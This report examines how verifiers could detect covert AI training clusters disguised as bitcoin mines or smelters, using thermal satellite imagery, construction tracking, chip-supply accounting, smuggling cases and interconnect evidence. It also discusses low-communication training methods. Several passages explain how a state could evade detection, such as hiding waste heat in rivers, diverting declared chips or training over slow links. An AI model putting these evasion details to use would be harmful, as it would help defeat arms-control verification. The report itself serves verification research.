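Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, examined whether satellites could confirm that a state had stopped making material for nuclear weapons. They also studied gaseous diffusion plants, which use enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers.

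The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW, or 2.6 kilowatts for each square metre of its three main buildings. A thermal image taken by the American satellite Landsat-5 in March 1994 clearly showed that the roofs were warmer than their surroundings, even though each pixel was 120 metres across. The roofs were harder to make out in an image from February 1991, probably because a stiff wind had cooled them, but plumes from the cooling towers were visible that day and showed that the plant was running.

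Lanzhou, in western China, was a harder case. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that the enrichment plant there would have drawn about 86 MW at its final capacity, nearly as much per square metre as Portsmouth. But its main building was only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat-5 thermal pixel. A thermal image from February 1989 showed no heat from the plant. Either the plant was not running, or the satellite had averaged its warmth with that of the cold ground beside it.

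Lanzhou is closer in size to the sites that a state might disguise, and it shows that a blank thermal image proves little when the pixels are large. Plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges were even harder to detect, because they use about a tenth as much electricity for the same output. Thermal images of two such plants, in the Netherlands and Germany, showed no convincing sign of heat.

A diffusion plant also has a much warmer roof than a data center would. The gas inside has to stay above about 70 °C, and the American plants put the hot machinery on the upper floor and let air out through roof vents. A data hall is usually cooler, and its operators want the heat to go to the cooling equipment rather than the roof. Zhang and von Hippel's evidence from cooling towers therefore applies to data centers better than their evidence from roofs.

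Their work also shows how a site could hide its heat in water. At Ozersk in the Urals, satellites detected reactor cooling water that was 10 to 15 °C warmer than the rest of a lake. But a large enough river, if the water mixes well, dilutes the heat until a satellite cannot detect it. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that water warmed by 15 °C would have to mix with about 75 times its volume to fall below 0.2 °C, the sensitivity of the best civilian thermal sensor then in orbit. By the same calculation, a 100 MW site would need a river flow of about 120 cubic metres a second, which many rivers exceed. The site would still need an intake, pumps and an outfall, which a supposed mine would have no obvious reason to pay for when fans are enough.

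### What 100 MW would look like to a thermal satellite

SatVu's thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine, released in December 2025, has 3.5-metre pixels, about 30 times finer than those of the Landsat satellites now in orbit. SatVu (2025) says the image shows which parts of the site were running and which were dormant. The release gives no temperatures or power estimate, so it is evidence that activity is visible from orbit, but not that it can be measured from there. The image was probably about two years old when it was released, although SatVu described it as near-real-time, because the company's first satellite failed in December 2023 and its second did not launch until March 2026.

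To estimate roughly how much the difference in pixel size matters, suppose a 100 MW site has a hall 200 metres square, and the air outside is 10 °C on a calm, clear night. The site's power density is then 2.5 kilowatts per square metre, almost the same as Portsmouth's.

A well-insulated roof lets through about 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. With air at 30 °C under the roof and 10 °C outside, 6 watts escape through each square metre, about 0.2% of the site's heat. A roof loses roughly 20 watts per square metre to the wind and sky for each degree it warms, so this one would be 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 °C warmer than the roof of an empty building. A bare steel roof over mining machines, with exhaust air at 40 °C beneath it, would be 8 or 9 °C warmer. Roof temperature could therefore help distinguish a cheap shed from a modern data hall, although the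 operator of a disguised cluster could choose either roof.

Nearly all the heat leaves through the cooling yard. Warm air is almost transparent at the wavelengths thermal satellites use, so the satellite mostly detects the fan blades and metal parts that the air has heated. Assume that these are as warm as the air and that the air leaves at 6 metres a second. The total area of the fan openings is then 5,600 ÷ 6, or about 930 square metres. A Landsat pixel 100 metres across covers 10,000 square metres, so if the whole cooling yard fell within one pixel, the openings would fill about 9% of it and raise its average temperature by 9% of 15 °C, or 1.4 °C. In general:

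contrast in °C = power in watts ÷ (1,200 × air speed × pixel area)

For a given amount of waste heat, cooler exhaust air does not make the site's pixel in a thermal image any cooler, because an operator who halves the air's temperature rise must move twice as much air, which takes twice the fan area at the same speed.

If the cooling units stand in rows around the hall, as they often do, four pixels might share the heat and each would be only 0.35 °C warmer. The sensors that Zhang and von Hippel considered could detect differences of 0.2 to 1 °C, and today's sensors are better. But neighbouring patches of soil, water and asphalt commonly differ by several degrees, so a verifier could not rely much on a single reading of 0.35 °C, or even 1.4 °C. A long series of images of the same place would be more convincing, particularly if it began before the site existed.

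In a thermal image with 3.5-metre pixels, fan openings might fill half of a pixel directly over a bank of fans, making it appear about 7.5 °C warmer than its surroundings. The cooling yard would stand out, and an analyst could see which units were running. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because bare metal looks colder to a thermal sensor than it is, and wind or sunshine would change the result.

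Without meter data, thermal images could also show whether a supposed mine shuts down during a price spike, because its fans and transformers should cool soon after the machines stop. A satellite would have to pass over in clear weather during the few hours of high prices, and each Landsat satellite returns only every 16 days. Lagonsin reports that SatVu hopes to offer up to 20 passes a day with a future satellite group, which would mean about five during a six-hour price spike.

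### What construction gives away

A data center changes constantly during construction but little from month to month once it is finished. The best study of this is the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst trained in reading satellite images. Builders first clear the land and lay foundations, then put up the steel frame, roof and outer walls. They install the cooling equipment and substations last, before the operator starts up the site.

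Images taken before the roof goes on can be the most useful, because the foundations may show where the rows of server racks will stand. Satellite operators keep old images, which the state cannot alter, so a verifier who becomes suspicious years later can still check them.

The first case in the study is a 100 MW data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the project in October 2024, and a free satellite image with 10-metre pixels confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which uses Ajman for comparison, the project was running more than a year late and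 was due in December 2026.

The company was probably exaggerating its progress for publicity. A state with a cover story would have different motives, but an analyst could check its claims the same way. If the state said a mine had opened in a particular month, the site should have had a working substation and cooling by then.

The second case is Colossus in Memphis, the older and smaller neighbour of Colossus 2. Its owner, then called xAI, moved into a disused appliance factory, so there was no new data hall to see. But the analyst could identify three substations, cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and rows of gas turbines around the factory. The city's utility had said that one of the substations would supply 150 MW. Another looked about the same size, so the analyst put it at 150 MW too, which matched the utility's announcements. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged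 from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

The substation estimate was more accurate, but it required a neighbouring substation of known capacity. The cooling estimate could be made without help from the utility. Both methods worked despite the old building, which suggests that hiding a cluster inside an existing factory would help a state less than it might hope. The building would attract no attention, but it would still need new power and cooling equipment outside.

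Images also exposed a broken rule at Colossus. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from that October showed 12, and by then xAI was allowed to keep 15 permanently. The turbines were easy to count because each one stands in the open and has its own exhaust stack. The rule also concerned the turbines themselves, whereas an agreement on AI training would concern what the chips do, which no such photograph could show.

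### How quickly a site can appear

The Galaxy campus went up much faster than Ajman. Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to follow the site from July 2025, when it was farmland and a small village, according to a summary by the news site Lebanon24. The first phase was in service about 15 months later, in late October 2026, when customers received nearly 200 MW of capacity. The land set aside for this phase covers about 45 hectares, and the main computing building has an area of 120,000 square metres.

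Other figures for the campus differ widely. Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues toured it in September and, in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026), put the first phase at 120 MW, delivered within a year, and the whole campus at up to 800 MW of IT power. *China opens world's largest AI computing industrial park in Inner Mongolia* (Sajid, 2026) reports Envision's plans for 2 GW and up to a million AI chips. The company announced that the campus had begun operating on 6 August, more than two months before the handover that Al Jazeera reported. Some of the gap in power figures may arise because some sources count IT power and others total power. An analyst counting coolers could easily tell 200 MW from 2 GW, but the difference between 120 MW and 200 MW is within the method's margin of error.

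Huawei took longer at Horinger. According to Epoch AI, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025, when the site had 42 MW of IT power. The site reached 87 MW in May 2026 and 170 MW that August. On average, buildings there took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

Data center construction may become much faster. According to Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Alibaba's cloud division says its modular design cuts construction time from the usual six to twelve months to 100 days. It is not clear what the 100 days include, and land clearing and a new grid connection could take longer. Still, a verifier checking each suspicious site every three months might get only one image of such a project between bare ground and a finished building. Free images from the European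 Sentinel-2 satellites, taken every few days, are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, but the verifier would need to buy sharper images to count the cooling units.

Fast construction also takes many workers. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers across 22 data center projects in the zone around Galaxy. The workers' vehicles and temporary housing would be visible from above, and many of them would know roughly what they were building.

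### Power lines and fibre

A site of 100 MW or more normally needs a high-voltage line and a substation with large transformers. In the United States, substations are usually open yards of gravel or concrete, which are easy to recognise. In China and the Gulf states they are often indoors, so an analyst may have to rely on the power lines leading to them. A substation next to a data hall may also serve other users. The Galaxy campus draws on 420 MW of Envision's own wind farms, so a verifier who examined only the public grid would underestimate its power supply.

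These connections roughly indicate a site's maximum load, but a mine or smelter of the same size would need much the same ones. Optical fibre usually reveals little more, because nearly all the communication between chips during AI training stays inside the building. A site that trains a model on its own needs only a modest outside connection, enough to bring in the training data and send out the finished model. A mine needs even less. Several new fibre routes, especially towards another large computing site, would be hard to explain at a supposed mine and might mean that the two sites were training a model together.

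Fibre routes are hard to find. Crews bury fibre in narrow trenches, which are visible for a few weeks at most and look much like trenches for water pipes or electric cables. Even if an analyst identified a route, the image would not show how many fibres it held or how much data they carried. Construction permits and telecoms companies' records would be better sources, but a cheating state could alter both.

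### What the images leave open

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are, and how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's view on power. Images can establish that a site has a large electrical load, roughly how large it is, and when the load began, often to within a few months.

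Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips still hold. Epoch AI mostly infers its published chip numbers from a site's power and the owner's known purchases, and even these estimates are uncertain when it does not know the owner. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in the same city as Galaxy, with 221 MW of IT power, and lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, only as a possible owner of the chips.

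At a disguised site the inference fails completely, because the supposed owner is a mining company or metal producer that claims to have no AI chips. A verifier might learn from images that the site uses 100 MW, has done so since a particular spring, and has dry coolers and few backup generators. Both a liquid-cooled mine and a training cluster with about 75,000 H100s would fit that description. To tell them apart without entering the building, the verifier would have to find out which machines arrived there.

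## Chip deliveries and chips that cannot be accounted for

Very few factories can make AI chips, so a verifier can count the chips they produce, subtract those at known sites, and see how many are unaccounted for. A state could disguise a site's electricity use, heat and buildings as those of a bitcoin mine and still leave a gap in this count.

### Counting from the factory

TSMC makes nearly all the logic, the part of an AI chip that calculates, and does most of the advanced packaging that joins it to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can do this packaging on a comparable scale. One firm's records can be checked against another's. For example, an H100 uses five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s should match five million stacks.

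In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Their reasons are that the supply chain is narrow, that covert sites may be hard to detect, and that several data centers may be able to train one model together. The calculation itself is simple:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips declared

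Declared chips are those at declared sites, ideally counted by inspectors. Retired chips are broken or scrapped, and a verifier would want to see them destroyed, because a state could otherwise write off working chips and move them elsewhere.

No state has had to declare its chips, so researchers use public estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates production from company revenue, chip prices, official disclosures and press reports. In most of its ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because most AI chips are only a few years old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns the chips to the companies that own them, but doesn't track where the chips are or what they are used for.

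### Filling in the balance

Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million chips runs to about the end of 2025. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world total. The 15.7 million with a known owner can stand in for the declared chips. With no deduction for retirement, the result is:

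20.2 million − 0 − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.12 million of the remainder belongs to Chinese customers as a group, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced, though that last figure is a guess rather than a calculation.

Identifying who owns most AI chips is easier than finding the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, however, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the 20.2 million. Its database has since grown to cover nearly half the world's capacity.

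The method's main weakness is that its answer is a small difference between two large numbers. If the production estimate were 10% too low, the true remainder would be 2 million higher, twice the 1 million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. An agreement that gave inspectors access to factory records would remove most of this error.

The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Google shipped about 800,000 of its own AI chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. A verifier who missed half of those would have lost track of another million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips went straight into monitored sites, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement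 began.

If one million chips cannot be accounted for, that number limits the total capacity hidden worldwide but is little help in judging any one site. The chips could fill a single disguised copy of Colossus 2, ten sites of 100,000 each, or thousands of university and company server rooms. The limit is therefore far too high to rule out a training cluster inside a supposed 100 MW bitcoin mine, which would need only about 75,000 chips.

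Some of the unaccounted-for chips may not be running. A commentator's newsletter, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same peak calculating speed as an H100, so this stockpile would equal more than half of the unexplained million.

Even the limit on the total holds only if the declared chips are where their owners say they are. Chips that leave a declared site after the count are still recorded as declared, and recent smuggling cases suggest that this can happen on a large scale.

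### Smuggling and diversion

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected public allegations that chips went missing or reached China illegally, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth reached China. It also says that the front company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. A verifier could similarly compare the chips that any owner of a declared site has bought with the space and power it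 has to run them.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and comes from press reporting. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents. This applies the balance formula to one company, and it worked because Nvidia knew how many chips it had delivered and had gone to count them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The best-established cases are much smaller. In the Hao Global case, for example, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

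Most smuggling presumably goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. It combines an estimate based on that assumption with another based on the number of sellers inside China and the volume each one handles. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median is only about 3% of the world's chips, but it would fill eight or nine 100 MW sites disguised as bitcoin mines.

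Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If the median is right and China declared only those 1.16 million, its declaration would omit more than a third of the chips in the country.

Much of that gap probably consists of chips scattered across many small orders. In 2024 the *New York Times* found sellers who described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one order of 2,000. A state would need about 300 orders of the typical size to collect 75,000 chips, and each would involve people who might talk. But a single scheme of the size alleged at Supermicro could supply the whole site.

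Trade statistics offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record every shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The check works only while the importing country publishes honest figures, and a state hiding a training site would have reason to stop doing so.

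Licences are a poor substitute for delivery records. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that the US government approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Many of the approved orders were listed as "not shipped". A verifier who treated approvals as deliveries could overcount China's chips by several hundred thousand.

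### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg reported in late November 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips from the recent Blackwell generation had reached a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times reprinted the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed and has ties to companies that invested in the site, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there.

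The reporters found the chips through loan documents. One company had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a 96-million-yuan loan, and the lender's filing included its serial number. A public warranty database matched that number to a rack made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Another firm's filings described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s. That firm had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", but their product code was for computing servers and each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a storage chassis.

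If each H200 server holds the usual eight chips, the H200s and the GB300 rack come to only about 440 H100-equivalents, at a site where local media have described plans for 800,000 servers. The construction plans are more informative because they give the site's total processing power and its energy supply. Bloomberg judged that chips from Chinese companies could hardly achieve that ratio of processing power to energy. A verifier with similar plans for a supposed mine could make the same calculation.

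It is doubtful how far this success would carry over to a disguised site. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so the companies had no reason to hide the chips from a Chinese bank. A state breaking an agreement could order its lenders to keep such filings private. Foreign manufacturers' records would be harder to erase, although Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who first bought the rack.

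### What each cover story would buy

| Goods | Training cluster | Bitcoin mine | Smelter | Ordinary cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing machines | AI chips in servers | Single-purpose mining machines | Control systems only | Conventional servers and often AI chips |
| Optical transceivers and fast switches | Very large numbers | Almost none | Almost none | Many, but fewer for each conventional server |
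| Liquid-cooling units | Many at newer sites | Some mines | A few, for power equipment | Mainly for AI halls |
| Large transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rectifiers for direct current | Yes |

A mining machine can perform only the calculation that bitcoin requires, so it is useless for training. A 100 MW mine would need about 28,000 of them, which would cost $112 million at an assumed $4,000 each. A training cluster of the same power would need about 9,400 servers with eight H100s each, which would cost $2.5 billion at the price on the Shanghai customs form. The owner of a fake mine would have to explain spending 22 times what the mining machines would cost, or the state would have to pay through someone else. The verifier should also ask for proof that the owner bought all 28,000 mining machines.

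A smelter has no use for AI chips, so a single traceable delivery would undermine the cover story. Real smelters buy heavy equipment such as rectifiers, which turn grid power into direct current, so a supposed smelter that never ordered any would be just as suspicious.

Cloud regions use the same chips as training sites, often from the same suppliers, so chip purchases cannot show which of the two a site is. Chips ordered for a cloud region can also be diverted to training sites disguised as mines or industrial plants. A state could order 150,000 chips for a declared cloud region, install half, and send the rest to a supposed bitcoin mine. The imports would look normal, and the deception would be discovered only when someone counted the chips in the region.

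Verifiers could track other goods as well as chips. A large AI cluster needs roughly two optical transceivers per chip, which let distant chips exchange data over fibre, so 75,000 chips would need about 150,000. Mining machines use cheap, ordinary network cable. However, several of the largest transceiver makers are Chinese, so an operator in China could buy them without creating an import record. Liquid-cooling units are weaker evidence because some mines use them too. Buyers order large transformers long in advance, so the orders often show when a site was planned, but not what it is for.

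### Chips made in China

The balance works best when a state imports its chips. China also makes its own, and Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs alone are equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s.

Cottier and Bye estimate from the sales figures that the Horinger campus had used 11% of all 910Cs by August 2026, assuming that chips go into service four months after their sale. They treat this as a sign that their estimate of about 105,000 such chips at the site is plausible. However, the sales figures could do little to rule out other large sites. The upper end of Epoch AI's ranges is typically about 1.5 times the central estimate. If that holds for the 910C, Huawei could have sold 450,000 more chips than estimated, enough for four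 more sites like Horinger.

The sales figures also don't show which companies have the chips, because Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers collectively. To trace chips to companies, a verifier would need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, so the verifier would know where the factories are. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would halt production at any plant that monitors could not track.

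US policy may be making this part of the balance harder to check. Some Chinese companies design their own chips and have Samsung or TSMC make them, which leaves records outside China. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for such orders, and both manufacturers have since halted some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule should reduce the number of chips China gets, but it also gives Chinese designers a reason to move production to domestic factories, whose output foreign governments can only estimate.

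### Checking where a chip is

US controls work mainly through licences, which depend on the buyer and the destination. Until November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without one, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* reports that a new rule requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and limits how much computing power Chinese firms can rent. The four Asian countries had ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

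A licence doesn't show where a chip goes after delivery. Sellers still rely on serial numbers and visits to find out, as in Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In late October 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) still treated such checks as an option policymakers were considering, with open questions about their cost and value.

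The usual proposal for checking a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip that was supposed to be in Singapore but was really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

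Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could use a computer in Singapore to answer for the chip. They expect the method to need new chips with better security, or an extra processor attached to existing ones. It might never cover many chips already in use, including smuggled ones. If a chip stopped answering, the verifier would have a warning but would not know where to look for the chip.

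Timing is also too coarse to catch the most likely kind of cheating inside one country. Ordinary network delays of a millisecond or so correspond to about 100 kilometres of distance, so the check could miss chips moved from a declared cloud region to a supposed mine across the same city. Scher and Thiergart suggest a low-tech alternative, in which inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

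## The fast network that links the chips

Inspectors and cameras can confirm that a declared site still holds its AI chips, but thousands of chips in one building can't train a frontier model until a fast network joins them. A bitcoin mine or a smelter has no use for such a network, so finding one would contradict either cover story. Newer training methods work with much slower links, so it is no longer safe to assume that every large training run needs a fast network.

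### What the chips exchange

No single chip can hold a frontier model, so operators divide the work in several ways at once. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter. In tensor parallelism, the chips in a group split the calculations inside each layer, so they must combine partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its output to the next.

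One slow link or failed chip holds up all the others. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips. Avraham and colleagues note that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The technicians who keep such a cluster running have to know that it is used for AI training.

Operators put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips that split a layer of the model usually share a server or a rack, while copies of the model average their gradients over slower links between racks.

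### How much data this is

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, training on 16,384 H100s at one step every five seconds, which is roughly the size and pace of Meta's run. Suppose each copy of the model occupies 128 chips. At two bytes per parameter, one copy's gradients come to 800 GB, or 6.25 GB for each chip. The usual way of averaging sends about twice that amount through each chip's link:

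6.25 GB × 2 ÷ 5 s = 2.5 GB/s = 20 Gbit/s per chip

That is the average over the whole step. If the chips had to wait for the exchange and the operator wanted it to take at most half a second, each chip would need 200 Gbit/s.

Chips that split a layer exchange far more. Suppose eight chips share eight layers, and each copy of the model processes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per step. If the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers of two bytes, the results for one layer take up 3.3 GB. The chips combine results of that size four times per layer, and each time every chip sends about 1.75 times the total:

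3.3 GB × 1.75 × 4 × 8 layers ÷ 5 s ≈ 37 GB/s ≈ 300 Gbit/s per chip

Again, this is an average, and the hardware has to be several times faster to keep the chips from waiting.

| Equipment | Link speed in each direction | Cabling |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining machine | 0.1 Gbit/s port, almost unused | One thin network cable |
| General cloud server | 25–200 Gbit/s | One or two cables to a switch in the same rack |
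| Server with eight H100s | 3,600 Gbit/s per chip inside the server, 400 to other servers | Circuit boards inside, mostly fibre outside |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 7,200 Gbit/s per chip inside the rack, 800 to other racks | Copper inside, mostly fibre outside |

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks double both of the GB300's speeds. A bitcoin mining machine, by contrast, uses about a kilobit per second, because it receives a new puzzle roughly every half minute and sends back a few short messages. All 28,000 machines in a 100 MW mine would use about 28 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections can carry. A single chip in the training example would use more than 10,000 times as much as the whole mine.

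General cloud servers fall in between. They have fast ports, but each mostly handles its own customers' work and can leave its port idle much of the time. Training needs the full speed of the network at every chip for weeks.

### What an inspector would see

In a GB300 rack, the network is the most conspicuous part after the servers. More than 5,000 copper cables, about three kilometres in total, run down the back and connect the chips to nine trays of switches in the middle. Copper can carry signals this fast for only a metre or two, which is why Nvidia packs 72 chips into one cabinet. The network is therefore part of the reason the racks are so dense and need extra cooling that is visible from outside.

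Huawei's 384-chip system spreads over 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. The racks are too far apart for copper, so fibre connects the chips. Each system uses nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, or about 18 per chip, compared with about two per chip in a cluster of Nvidia racks. An inspector would therefore see much more fibre at a Chinese site than at an American site of the same size.

Between racks, bundles of fibre run through overhead trays to rows of switches. In the training example, a network that let all 16,384 chips exchange data at full speed would need about 1,280 switches with 64 ports each. A 100 MW mine would also have hundreds of switches, because its 28,000 machines each need a port, so the inspector should check the speed of the ports as well as the number of switches. Mines use cheap office switches, while the ports in a training cluster are thousands of times faster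 than a mining machine can use.

The network also limits how far apart the halls of one cluster can be. Avraham and colleagues put the delay between chips in a conventional cluster at under 10 microseconds, and light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. *mai 1*, a set of notes on a Microsoft model, gives a recent example in which 8,192 chips trained the model as one cluster at a single site. The owner of a bitcoin mine can spread its machines over any number of sheds, and has good reason to because they need air for cooling.

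A scientific supercomputer is the best innocent explanation for a fast network, because simulations of weather or nuclear reactions also need one. But such a machine could also train a large model. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on public European machines. People had considered this unfeasible, partly because of the interconnect. Calling the site a supercomputer would also contradict any claim that it was a mine or smelter.

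The network isn't visible to satellites, and it adds too little to the power load to stand out. To use it as evidence, a verifier needs to get inside the site, obtain records from the makers of the switches and transceivers, or talk to someone who installed the cables. Cabling crews and network engineers are useful witnesses because they can tell whether thousands of chips form one cluster or many small ones, which an electrician might not know.

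### Training over slow links

The methods that weaken this evidence began with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train language models on groups of chips with poor connections between them. In their method, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. Each group then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last synchronisation, and the groups average these changes:

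update = average over all copies of (parameters at last synchronisation − parameters now)

Every copy applies the update, with some momentum from earlier updates, so all copies resume training from the same point. With eight groups, the method did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

The groups' copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations, and averaging them wastes some of the training. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that this loss shrinks as models grow, so a verifier can't count on the method failing at the frontier.

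Later versions spread the traffic more evenly and compress the updates. Suppose two sites each hold the 400-billion-parameter model and take a step every five seconds. If they averaged gradients at every step, each would have to send 800 GB every five seconds, or 1,280 Gbit/s. If they synchronised every 100 steps and compressed each update 146-fold, as one recent run did, each would send about 11 GB every 500 seconds, or 0.18 Gbit/s, which a good office connection could carry. A lack of new fibre between two sites would therefore no longer show that they were working separately.

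### The largest runs

| Model | Parameters | Links between groups | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Internet | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| DiLoCoX-107B (2025) | 107 billion | 1 Gbit/s | No independent figure |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 Gbit/s up | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google test model (2026) | 12 billion | 2–5 Gbit/s | Over 20 times faster than synchronised training |
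| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Home and office internet | 63% of a conventional H100 cluster's |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a large run. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds. The model scored about the same on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Differences in text quality might explain much of that result.

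The reported link speeds do not match the reported timing. An update compressed 146-fold would be about 2 GB, and each participant had to download about 16 of them per round. At 0.5 Gbit/s, the downloads would take more than eight minutes, and the chips would have been computing only about 70% of the time. At 500 megabytes per second, eight times faster, they would take close to the reported 70 seconds, so the stated unit may be wrong. At either speed, the links were far slower than those inside a data center.

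The record for size is in dispute. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claimed in a press release that it had trained its 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. The company had not released the model at the time of the claim, and it promised to retrain the model in public.

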